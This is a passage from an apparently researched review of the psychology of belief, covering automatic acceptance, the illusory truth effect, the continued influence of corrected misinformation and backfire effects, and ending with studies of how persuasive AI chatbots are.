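Children with weaker executive function remembered denied statements less accurately, even after the researchers allowed for age, but did no worse on confirmed ones. The Spinozan model predicts this pattern if rejecting a statement takes mental control. The pattern would also appear if these children tended to answer "yes" when unsure, because "yes" was the right answer for every confirmed statement.

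The researchers therefore began a follow-up in which children choose between two descriptions, such as prickly or smooth fur. With 111 of a planned 181 children tested, those with weaker executive function still had trouble when the expert had only said "No, that's wrong!" They had no such trouble when the expert had named the correct property instead.

A habit of saying "yes" can't explain these early results, but guessing from memory could. If a child hears that modis have prickly fur and forgets the expert's "no", she remembers only the prickly description. She may choose it for that reason, without having believed it when she heard it. When the expert instead says that the fur is smooth, she has heard both descriptions, and the correct one came from the expert.

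### A duty to guard what one reads

If people can't help accepting what they understand, it seems unfair to blame them for it. The philosophers Neil Levy and Eric Mandelbaum make this point with an example that Bongiorno retells, in which a brick falls on your head and causes you to believe there are only ten planets in the universe. Since you did no reasoning, you can't have reasoned badly. Levy and Mandelbaum think people acquire beliefs from sentences in much the same way.

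People can often choose which claims they are exposed to, though, for example by deciding which television channel to watch. Levy and Mandelbaum argue that people have to consider risks when they act, and that exposure to false or immoral claims carries a risk of believing them. According to Peters, they conclude that anyone who knows about this risk is obliged to take it into account.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a popular version of the same advice in his 2007 essay "Do We Believe Everything We're Told?" He urged readers to be more careful with unreliable information, especially while doing something else. In 2023, *Do we automatically accept propositions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether anyone had investigated the idea deeply. By then Nadarevic, Pantazi and others had published most of the experiments that count against it.

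Peters objects that knowing about the tendency might be enough to weaken it. He compares it with stereotyping, which also seems automatic. Moskowitz and Li asked people to write about a time when they had failed to treat African American men as equals. Afterwards, seeing pictures of Black faces slowed these people's recognition of words that fit a stereotype, instead of speeding it up. None of them reported trying to resist the stereotype. Peters suggests that someone who learns that she is gullible might form a similar unconscious goal.

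He offers this only as a possibility, and it is a fairly remote one, because writing about a personal failure is likely to affect someone more than reading about a theory of belief. But Levy and Mandelbaum do need to show that people who know about automatic belief are still subject to it, and the studies they cite all involved people who had never heard of it. Peters himself favours a different duty, which is to tell judges and jurors how easily they may accept claims that the evidence doesn't support.

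A duty to avoid falsehoods also has drawbacks. A reader usually can't tell which claims are false until she has read them, and if she avoids those that sound false to her, she will never find out where she is wrong. Jurors and fact-checkers couldn't do their work. If she reads a falsehood and promptly rejects it, having briefly accepted it does her no harm. The danger is that she will fail to reject it or will forget that she did.

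That danger doesn't depend on automatic belief. Someone who reads a claim neutrally, marks it as doubtful and later forgets the mark is just as exposed to it, so a modest version of the duty still holds even if Mandelbaum is wrong. The engineer's job is to find false reports, so she can't meet the duty by refusing to read them. She can avoid reading them while doing something else, and she can write down her doubts about each one before moving on to the next.

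## Why repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Even a claim that someone read, doubted and forgot may affect her when she sees it again. This effect is easy to mistake for automatic belief, because in both cases mere exposure to a claim seems to make people believe it.

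But automatic belief, if it exists, happens the first time someone understands a statement. The illusory truth effect is a difference in how true people rate repeated statements and new ones, and they understand both kinds. It is also only a shift in ratings, so someone can rate a claim slightly higher the second time and still think it is false.

### How large the effect is

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first showed that repeated claims seem truer in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people read 60 plausible but obscure statements, such as the false claim that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial, and rated their confidence in the truth or falsity of each one. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false,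 while ratings of the others stayed the same.

Many later experiments take place in a single session. Participants first read statements while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The repetition effect is the average truth rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Which statements are repeated varies between participants, so the repeated ones aren't simply more plausible.

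*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.50 standard deviations, and truer than they had rated the same statements on first reading by 0.39. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

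That figure includes a correction for publication bias. There were fewer small studies with weak results than expected, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect. Small studies should fail to detect a modest effect more than 4% of the time, so some nonsignificant results probably went unpublished. Ye and colleagues therefore estimated what a very precise study would find. The estimated effect was smaller but still well above zero.

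The corrected effect, 0.37 standard deviations, is small on a rating scale. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) calculated that a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale was about 0.20 standard deviations, so the corrected effect would be about a fifth of a point. Uncorrected results are larger. In 17 studies the paper reviewed, repetition raised ratings by an average of 0.45 points on six- or seven-point scales, with a range of 0.13 to 1.30.

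*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* describes a database of individual answers from many of these experiments. In TED's running analysis, repetition raises ratings by about 8% of the scale, or half a point on a seven-point scale. When people can answer only "true" or "false", the estimates imply that an average person calls an average new statement true about 50% of the time and a repeated one about 65%. These figures may be too high, because the database includes only studies with openly available data and the analysis doesn't correct for publication bias.

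The effect is also smaller for news headlines. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.17 standard deviations for headlines, compared with 0.41 for trivia and similar statements. One reason may be that researchers choose trivia that participants can't judge, whereas readers often have some idea whether a headline is plausible.

### Four explanations and a test

The most widely accepted explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which someone reads and understands a statement. A participant who has already read the sentence about the capybara finds it a little easier to read the second time. She doesn't notice why it feels easy, and takes the ease as a sign that the sentence is true. This is often reasonable, because people meet true statements more often than false ones and so find them easier to process.

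Two findings support this account. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, statements seem truer when their colour makes them easier to read, even without repetition. The effect of repetition can also reverse if participants learn during an experiment that statements that are easy to process tend to be false. This suggests that people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth and can learn the opposite.

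Another possibility is familiarity. The participant may recognise the capybara sentence, or just feel that she has come across it somewhere, and think that this makes it more likely to be true. A third explanation is that she remembers the claim but forgets that it came from the experiment. She may then attribute it to a more reliable source, such as an encyclopaedia.

A newer explanation, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens connections in memory. Reading the sentence activates what the participant knows about capybaras and marsupials and strengthens the link between them. When she reads it again, its parts fit together better, so she judges it truer. On this theory, the effect requires the same meaning but not the same wording. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was at least as large for reworded statements as for exact repetitions, though only 16 of their 366 results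 came from reworded ones. Fluency can also explain this, if repetition makes it easier to grasp the idea rather than to read the words.

More than one explanation may be right. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) used a processing tree model to separate the effect of deliberately recollecting a statement from the automatic effect of fluency.

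The explanations make different predictions about how the effect changes over time. Fluency and familiarity fade, so the effect should be largest straight after the first reading. If the effect depends on people forgetting the source, it should grow with time. Some versions of the fluency account also predict a weak effect at first, because people who remember just reading a statement should realise why it feels easy and discount the feeling.

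Henderson and colleagues tested this on 567 British adults. Participants first sorted 64 obscure statements into topics such as geography and sport. They then rated 16 of these statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and did the same with different statements a day, a week and a month later.

| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Participants who rated repeated statements higher |
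|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The effect was still statistically significant after a month, but about four-fifths of it had disappeared. The decline counts against source forgetting as the main cause, and against the idea that people discount fluency when the repetition is obvious. It doesn't help us choose between fluency and familiarity, because both predict a decline.

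The journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected the data, so a disappointing result would still have been published. One weakness is that all participants went through the delays in the same order. By the fourth session, they had had more practice with the task and more chance to guess its purpose, which may have contributed to the decline.

The pattern is less regular across studies. Dechêne and colleagues found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect. In the newer meta-analysis, the effect is 0.46 standard deviations with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. But these studies differ in their materials and tasks as well as in delay, so comparing them is less informative than following the same people over time.

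### Known falsehoods and absurd claims

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and three colleagues reported that repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Psychologists had long assumed that it affected only people who didn't. One of the statements the researchers tested was "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant in Greek mythology." Even among people who later showed they knew that the giant is a cyclops, those who had read the statement twice rated it truer than those who had read it once.

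*Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) discusses the model that Fazio and her colleagues proposed to explain this. In their model, people can go by fluency, or how easy a statement feels, before they search their memory, so they sometimes never consult what they know. This fitted participants' answers better than a model in which people search their memory first and use fluency only when they find nothing. In that case, knowing about the cyclops would have protected them.

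Absurd claims seemed at first to be an exception. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that seeing a false headline once made it seem more accurate later, but that repeating "The Earth is a perfect square" had no such effect.

Repetition could raise the plausibility of every claim by the same amount without visibly changing how often people judge absurd claims true. Suppose a person's impression of a statement varies from moment to moment around its plausibility, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and she answers "true" whenever the impression is above 0.5. If repetition adds 0.1 to the impression, the chance of a "true" answer rises from 50% to 58% for a statement with a plausibility of 0.5, but only from 2.3% to 3.6% for one with a plausibility of −0.5. The smaller increase would be hard to detect in an experiment.

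If the boost is equal for plausible and implausible statements, the visible effect should peak at statements that about half of people call true. In an experiment with 503 people and 80 statements, ranging from the absurd to the obvious, the effect peaked at 53% "true" answers (confidence interval 49% to 59%). This is consistent with an equal boost, though with only 80 statements a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille later found in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (2022) that repetition raises the perceived truth of highly implausible statements.

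An earlier study also suggested that repetition affects trivia about four times as much as conspiracy theories. Bowes and Fazio (2026) suspected that the conspiracy theories in that study were less plausible than the trivia. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, they matched 36 conspiracy claims with 36 equally plausible false trivia statements and showed them to 296 American adults. On a six-point scale, repetition raised the average truth rating of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two increases wasn't quite statistically significant (p = .061).

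Both increases are small, and all four averages are on the "false" side of the scale's midpoint, 3.5. On average, participants still doubted these claims after encountering them twice.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The more often a statement was repeated, the truer it seemed, but the largest increase came the second time people saw it, and each further repetition added less.

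### Asking for a judgment at first reading

The effect of repetition depends a good deal on what people do when they first encounter a statement. In the results that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.47 standard deviations when participants had only read or listened to the statements and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. It was 0.10, not clearly different from zero, when they had judged whether each statement was true.

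Judging a statement when they first read it may prompt people to recall what they know, so that they rely less on fluency later. They may also remember their first rating and repeat it to be consistent, although the reduction in the effect persists even when researchers control for memory of the statements. The reduction seems to disappear after about two days. This probably explains the results of a well-known study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, who asked participants to judge the statements at first reading and found no effect ten minutes later but a clear one after a week.

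General warnings that some statements are false seem to help less. The effect of repetition was 0.34 standard deviations when participants were warned before the first reading and 0.44 when they weren't, and the difference wasn't significant once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. But many older papers don't mention whether participants were warned, and some experiments have found that warnings help, so this comparison is weak evidence that they don't.

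Information about a particular statement has a stronger influence. When participants learned that a statement was false, for example from its source or from later feedback, the repetition effect reversed, and they rated the repeated statement as less true than new ones (−0.18). There is much less evidence on simple warning labels, with five results that average about zero.

### What repetition implies about automatic belief

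Experiments on repetition can't directly test whether understanding a claim includes accepting it, which is the first premise of the argument about overseers. If it does, participants accept the new statements as well as the repeated ones, and something else must explain why they rate the repeated ones as truer.

Repeated claims may seem truer because people accept a statement when they first read it, store it as true unless they reject it, and find that record when they read it again. Ye and colleagues consider a similar idea in their discussion of the referential theory, where they suggest that people who read passively may implicitly assume that statements are true. This would explain why repetition has a weaker effect when people judge statements at first reading, since judging gives them an occasion to reject the false ones.

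Two other results fit this account less well. If people need time to reject what they have accepted, a longer first reading should weaken the effect, but studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds found a larger effect than studies that showed it for less time. And if people already store unjudged statements as true, telling them that a statement is true should add nothing, yet the effect was larger for statements that carried some sign of being true (0.70) than for those with no sign either way (0.43). Neither finding is secure, because both lost statistical significance under one set of assumptions about missing data.

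*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make people more likely to judge information fake. This makes sense if people use a vague feeling of ease or familiarity to answer whatever question they are asked, but it would be odd if repetition worked by strengthening a belief.

The ratings of new statements are also hard for the Spinozan model to explain. Henderson's participants gave them an average of about 4.1, almost exactly the middle of the scale, although the statements were too obscure for most people to have a reason to reject them. That average could come from a mixture of confident "true" and "false" ratings, so it doesn't prove that people were undecided. Defenders of the model who dismiss ratings because they are conscious judgments can't use the illusory truth effect as evidence, since it is also measured by ratings.

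The size of the repetition effect also makes familiarity a more credible explanation for the results of Gilbert's glark study. In that study, speed-reading a sentence multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.6 for false sentences and 2.1 for true ones. In TED, repetition multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.8 on average. The comparison is rough because the materials and designs differ, but it suggests that ordinary repetition could have produced all of Gilbert's result.

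The effect gives more support to the fourth premise, that unexamined claims go on influencing people. A single reading can make a claim seem truer even a month later, though by then only by about a seventh of a point on a seven-point scale. The engineer who reads a false test report in the morning may find the same claim slightly more credible when an afternoon summary or a chatbot repeats it, even if she never accepted it the first time. That could be enough for her to approve the release if she was already close to doing so, but it would be unlikely to overcome a clear reason for doubt.

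### Language models as participants

Some researchers now use language models in place of people in simulations of social media. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (September 2026), Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested whether four small models show the illusory truth effect. Each model saw one post repeated in five successive news feeds, then rated it alongside three new claims. Repetition raised one model's truth ratings in particular, and raised another's ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest alike. A third model gave repeated claims no higher truth ratings, and the fourth rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects. The researchers used the human effect as the standard for judging the models and did not test it, so their results aren't evidence of whether people show the effect or why. A researcher who relied on such simulations could reach opposite conclusions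 by choosing a different model.

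## Why corrected claims keep influencing people

People sometimes keep using a claim in their reasoning after they have understood a correction to it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Unlike the illusory truth effect, it doesn't require people to see the claim more than once. Researchers study how much of the claim's influence remains after the correction.

### A fire in a warehouse

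Most experiments on the effect follow a design that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced in 1988 and that *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) popularized. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. They first read that the closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, then later read a message from a police investigator saying it was empty. A control group reads the same story but learns from the start that the closet was empty.

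Everyone then answers questions about the story. Some questions test memory for its facts, including the correction. Others require inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, and researchers count how many of the answers rely on the paint or the gas. If people who read the claim and its correction give more of these answers than the control group, the withdrawn claim is still influencing them.

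Johnson and Seifert's two groups remembered the story similarly well, but the group that had read about the paint and gas used them far more often to explain the fire. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with a French translation and 44 participants. Each of six inference questions had four possible answers, one of which involved the withdrawn claim, and participants divided ten points among them. Someone with no preference would give the withdrawn claim 15 points in total. The control group gave it 15.8 and the other group 21.7 (p = .028). The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original one, and the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29).

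An earlier attempt had a less clear outcome. In two experiments reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019), the control group never read the message about the paint and gas, but did read the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. The control group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had first read about them as fact. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the mention in the correction had been enough to influence the control group. Laurent and colleagues point out that the correction may instead have worked completely, so that neither group was influenced. A third group that had never read about paint or gas could have shown which explanation was right.

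### A gap in the story or a forgotten correction

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of an event in which each thing that happens has a cause. In the warehouse story, the gas cylinders explain the explosions. If a reader removes them from her model, the explosions have no cause, and she may prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one with a gap.

If this is right, a correction should work better when it fills the gap with another cause, for example by saying that investigators found evidence of arson. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports that several studies have found that an alternative cause weakens the effect but often doesn't eliminate it. The effect is also stronger when the withdrawn claim is central to explaining what happened.

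The other explanation is that readers store both the claim and the correction but fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering that the closet was empty takes effort. This is similar to losing the "false" tag in Gilbert's experiments. The effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the correction less well, which supports this explanation.

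Before 1994, psychologists often attributed the continued influence of corrected claims to the difficulty of editing memory. A reader who believes the claim about the gas cylinders draws further conclusions from it, and may not revise all of them after the correction. But Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on the claim as much when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later, after they had presumably drawn more conclusions. A gap in the mental model could still explain this result, because even an immediate correction leaves the explosions unexplained.

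Hey and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had stopped taking water from a river because of dead fish. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with a poor record. Half of the participants learned who the source was and how credible they were just before reading the source's statement. The rest learned this only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about how they understood the situation.

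After 45 minutes of other tasks, participants rated statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident". Those who knew about the sources in advance blamed the company more if the accuser was credible, and less if the person correcting the accusation was credible. Credibility made no detectable difference for those who learned about the sources afterwards.

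All participants knew about the sources well before the final ratings. If the continued influence effect depended only on what people retrieve when they make those ratings, credibility should have mattered in both groups. The result suggests that people settle on an interpretation while reading and then rely on it. But answering nine questions may have made participants less willing to revise their first interpretation. The interpretation that Hey and colleagues measured also explained only part of the effect of the correcting source's credibility, so a failure to update the mental model is probably not the whole explanation.

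### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections didn't quite eliminate the influence of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of −.05 (p = .045), or about 0.10 standard deviations. This is tiny compared with the original 1.52 and only just distinguishable from zero.

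Results vary a good deal around this average, however. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had encountered the claim several times, or when the correction was delayed. The effect of delay doesn't fit easily with Johnson and Seifert's finding that an immediate correction worked no better than a later one, though their delay was only as long as it took to read part of a short story.

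Corrections can help a lot even if they don't remove all of a false claim's influence. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies, found that corrections reduced belief in misinformation with an average correlation of .35, or about 0.75 standard deviations. The correlation was .48 for misinformation that researchers had made up but only .14 for real-world misinformation. Experiments that use invented events, such as fires, may therefore make corrections look more effective than they usually are.

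A recent dispute shows how easily people can confuse how much a correction reduces belief in a claim with how much the claim still influences people afterward. Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 3 out of 10 if they have never read it, 7 if they have, and 5 if they have read both the claim and a correction. The correction lowers belief by two points, but belief is still two points higher than if they had never read the claim.

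In a 2023 meta-analysis on science misinformation, Chan and Albarracín counted the first kind of difference as positive and the second as negative, then averaged them. In this example the average would be zero, even though the correction removed half of the error. Their actual average was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were "on average, not successful". In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this result came from pooling two different effects. They added that other researchers were citing it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

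In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) answered that they had never said corrections had no effect. Measured on its own, the benefit of corrections was 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They had combined the two measures partly because only 28% of the experiments provided both.

Butler and colleagues are right that an average near zero doesn't mean corrections fail. But Chan and Albarracín also found signs of publication bias. Studies in which corrections did little seem to be missing from the published research, as do studies in which little misinformation persisted. So both the benefit of corrections and the remaining influence of corrected claims may be smaller than published studies suggest.

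### When it is reasonable to keep believing

Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that continued influence is often rational, though researchers usually treat it as a mistake. A reader who sees a claim and then a correction has two sources that contradict each other, and she has to decide how much to trust each. If she has reason to doubt the correction, she should still give the claim some weight.

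Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weight. For a claim and a report about it, the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the closet contained paint, or odds of 1 to 4. (These numbers are invented.) An investigator then reports that it did. He would say this 80% of the time if there was paint and 10% of the time if there wasn't, so his report multiplies the odds by 8. The odds are now 2 to 1, so the reader should be about 67% confident that there was paint.

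Then someone else says that the closet was empty. How far her confidence should fall depends on who it is.

| Who says the closet was empty | Chance of saying so if it was empty | Chance of saying so if there was paint | Reader's confidence in the paint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forensic laboratory | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| A second investigator, as reliable as the first | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| The warehouse owner, who would be liable for the paint | 90% | 60% | 57% |

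The owner would probably deny the paint whether or not it was there, so the denial divides the odds by only 1.5, and a reader who hears it should remain 57% confident. A control group that had heard neither report would be at 20%, so in an experiment she would seem to show a large continued influence effect, even though she has made no mistake. *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) similarly calls the effect rational when the source of the correction is less credible than the source of the claim.

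The example assumes that the two sources are independent. Desai and colleagues use a more complicated model, in which the second source knows what the first one said. If the first investigator had instead withdrawn his own report because he had looked in the wrong closet, the report would no longer be evidence of paint, and the reader should go back to 20%. If she stayed at 57%, she would be making the mistake that psychologists usually have in mind.

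In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2019), Madsen, Desai and Pilditch gave 101 people four short news stories. The participants estimated how likely the sources were to make false reports, and the researchers used the average estimates to calculate what a rational reader should believe. By this calculation, belief in a withdrawn claim should stay above its starting level, while trust in the sources should fall.

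Participants lost trust in sources that had been contradicted. They still relied on the withdrawn claim when they rated statements about the stories, which is the usual continued influence effect. But when the researchers asked directly how likely the claim was, participants discounted it too much. They gave lower probabilities than they should have under the model, and even lower than their estimated starting point.

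The 2020 paper's analysis of individuals also found that very few could carry out the full calculation. So the rational account shows that some continued influence is justified, but not that people reach it by weighing the sources correctly. The waterworks experiment raises a similar doubt. A rational reader should take a source's credibility into account whenever she learns about it, but participants who learned about it after reading the statements seem to have ignored it.

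Still, the effect probably occurs partly because some people doubt the correction. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, cite a 2020 study by O'Rear and Radvansky in which the effect appeared only among people who didn't believe the correction. In their own experiment, 200 Americans read that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe and that a second prosecutor had denied it. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about 8 points out of 100. After the denial, belief fell back to roughly where it started, even among participants who supported the opposing party.

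This is evidence that people can discard a corrected claim, but the test was easy. The accusation had changed participants' beliefs only slightly, so there was little influence left to detect. They also answered the same direct question three times, and could move the slider back to its first position. In the warehouse experiments, participants explain other events instead, and may rely on a withdrawn claim without noticing.

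### Whether corrections can backfire

For some years, many people thought that corrections could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. They called this a backfire effect. One explanation was that people argue against unwelcome facts to defend their political identity, and persuade themselves further in the process.

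In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They included the kind of divisive political issues on which backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that reliably caused it. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

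An early version of this research partly supported the original finding. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported that after Wood and Porter had tested corrections on 36 issues with 8,100 people, only the one about Iraqi weapons had backfired. A simpler wording of that correction did not backfire. The 2010 result may therefore have been real for that issue, wording and time, but it was a poor guide to corrections in general.

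A different kind of backfire could occur without any political motive. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, and repetition makes claims seem truer, so the correction might strengthen the claim. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration to an unpublished study of a flyer that set "myths" about the flu vaccine beside "facts". Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues also reported a backfire with vaccine misinformation, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, could not reproduce it.

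Some apparent backfires may be noise. If people rate the same claim twice, some will give it a higher rating the second time, whether or not they read a correction in between. To show that a correction backfired, researchers need to compare people who read it with a group that rated the claim twice without a correction.

Nyhan himself now thinks researchers and journalists exaggerated the finding. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Backfire may still occur in unusual circumstances, but the evidence doesn't justify withholding a correction for fear of it.

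### How this differs from automatic acceptance

Researchers sometimes cite the continued influence effect as support for automatic belief, since in both cases people use information they know, or once knew, to be false. But participants in the warehouse experiments had good reason to believe the claim when they first read it, because it came in what looked like a news report and nothing suggested it was wrong. Someone with a Cartesian mind would have considered the claim, judged it true and used it to explain the fire. When the correction arrived, she would have had the same gap to fill and the same difficulty remembering the correction as someone who had accepted the claim automatically.

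The effect is therefore almost no evidence for the first premise of the argument about overseers, that understanding a claim includes accepting it. To test that premise, researchers have to tell people that a claim is false before they have any reason to believe it, as in the robbery experiments that used a separate voice for the false details.

Connor Desai and Reimers's control group comes closer to such a test, because its members read about the paint and gas only in a sentence saying that neither was there. If these people did rely on the paint and gas, a Spinozan could say that they had accepted the denied claim by understanding it. But they also learned from the sentence that someone had reported the paint, which is some evidence that it was there, and the sentence gave them a ready answer to questions about what had caused the explosions.

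Evidence from general warnings doesn't show which of the two ideas is right either. The effect persists even when researchers tell people in advance that misinformation can go on influencing them. We would expect this if acceptance were compulsory, but it could also happen if it weren't, because the warning doesn't identify the false claim and people still have reason to believe that claim when they read it.

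The effect is much more relevant to the fourth premise, that acceptance persists and guides decisions if nobody undoes it. It suggests that a claim can sometimes keep guiding decisions even after somebody has corrected it. Suppose a colleague tells the engineer that the report of passing tests was wrong but doesn't explain what happened. A week later, while looking for the cause of a fault, she checks that change last because she remembers it as having passed. She might have been less likely to do this if her colleague had explained that the testing system crashed before it reached the change. Going by the average figures, even a correction without an explanation would probably have removed most of the report's influence, but in the original story nobody corrects the report.

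## How far AI systems change beliefs, and by what route

The engineer's AI system has no instructions to persuade her of anything, but most research on AI and belief concerns chatbots that are instructed to persuade. In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers usually compare these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and report the difference between the groups in points on the scale.

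### How much one conversation changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in Britain, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Larger models were more persuasive, but the training developers add after a model's initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, about twice the gain the researchers would expect from a tenfold increase in computing power.

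Elections are a harder test of AI persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and had by far the smallest effect in the United States. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that this was because Americans already knew a lot about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

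In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their 2024 finding that talking to a chatbot weakens belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and why, and the chatbot answered their reasons.

Early comparisons with human persuaders gave mixed results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in debates involving 820 people, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had personal information about the other debater. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the available studies and found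 no overall difference between models and people.

Newer models have since out-persuaded much stronger opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for persuading people. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than that. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more than a control group after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers.

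| Subject | Models | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues (2025) | 19, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Elections in three countries (2025) | Several, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Over 2,300 in the US and 2,100 in Poland | 2–3 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month (US) |
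| British policies, AI against human persuaders (2026) | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,055 | About 13 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Conspiracy theories (2026) | GPT-4 in one experiment, GPT-5.2 in another | 1,290 and 903 | Belief fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points | Not reported |

In the experiment with GPT-5.2, belief also fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the chatbot about something else, so discussing the belief accounts for about 13 points of the drop in the main group.

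A shift of ten points is large for political persuasion. Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising changes less than one percentage point of votes. But five to ten months after the contest between AI systems and people, only about a seventh of the AI effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, given the donations and the months-long effect, since people have little reason to keep up a polite answer for that long.

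### Outside paid surveys

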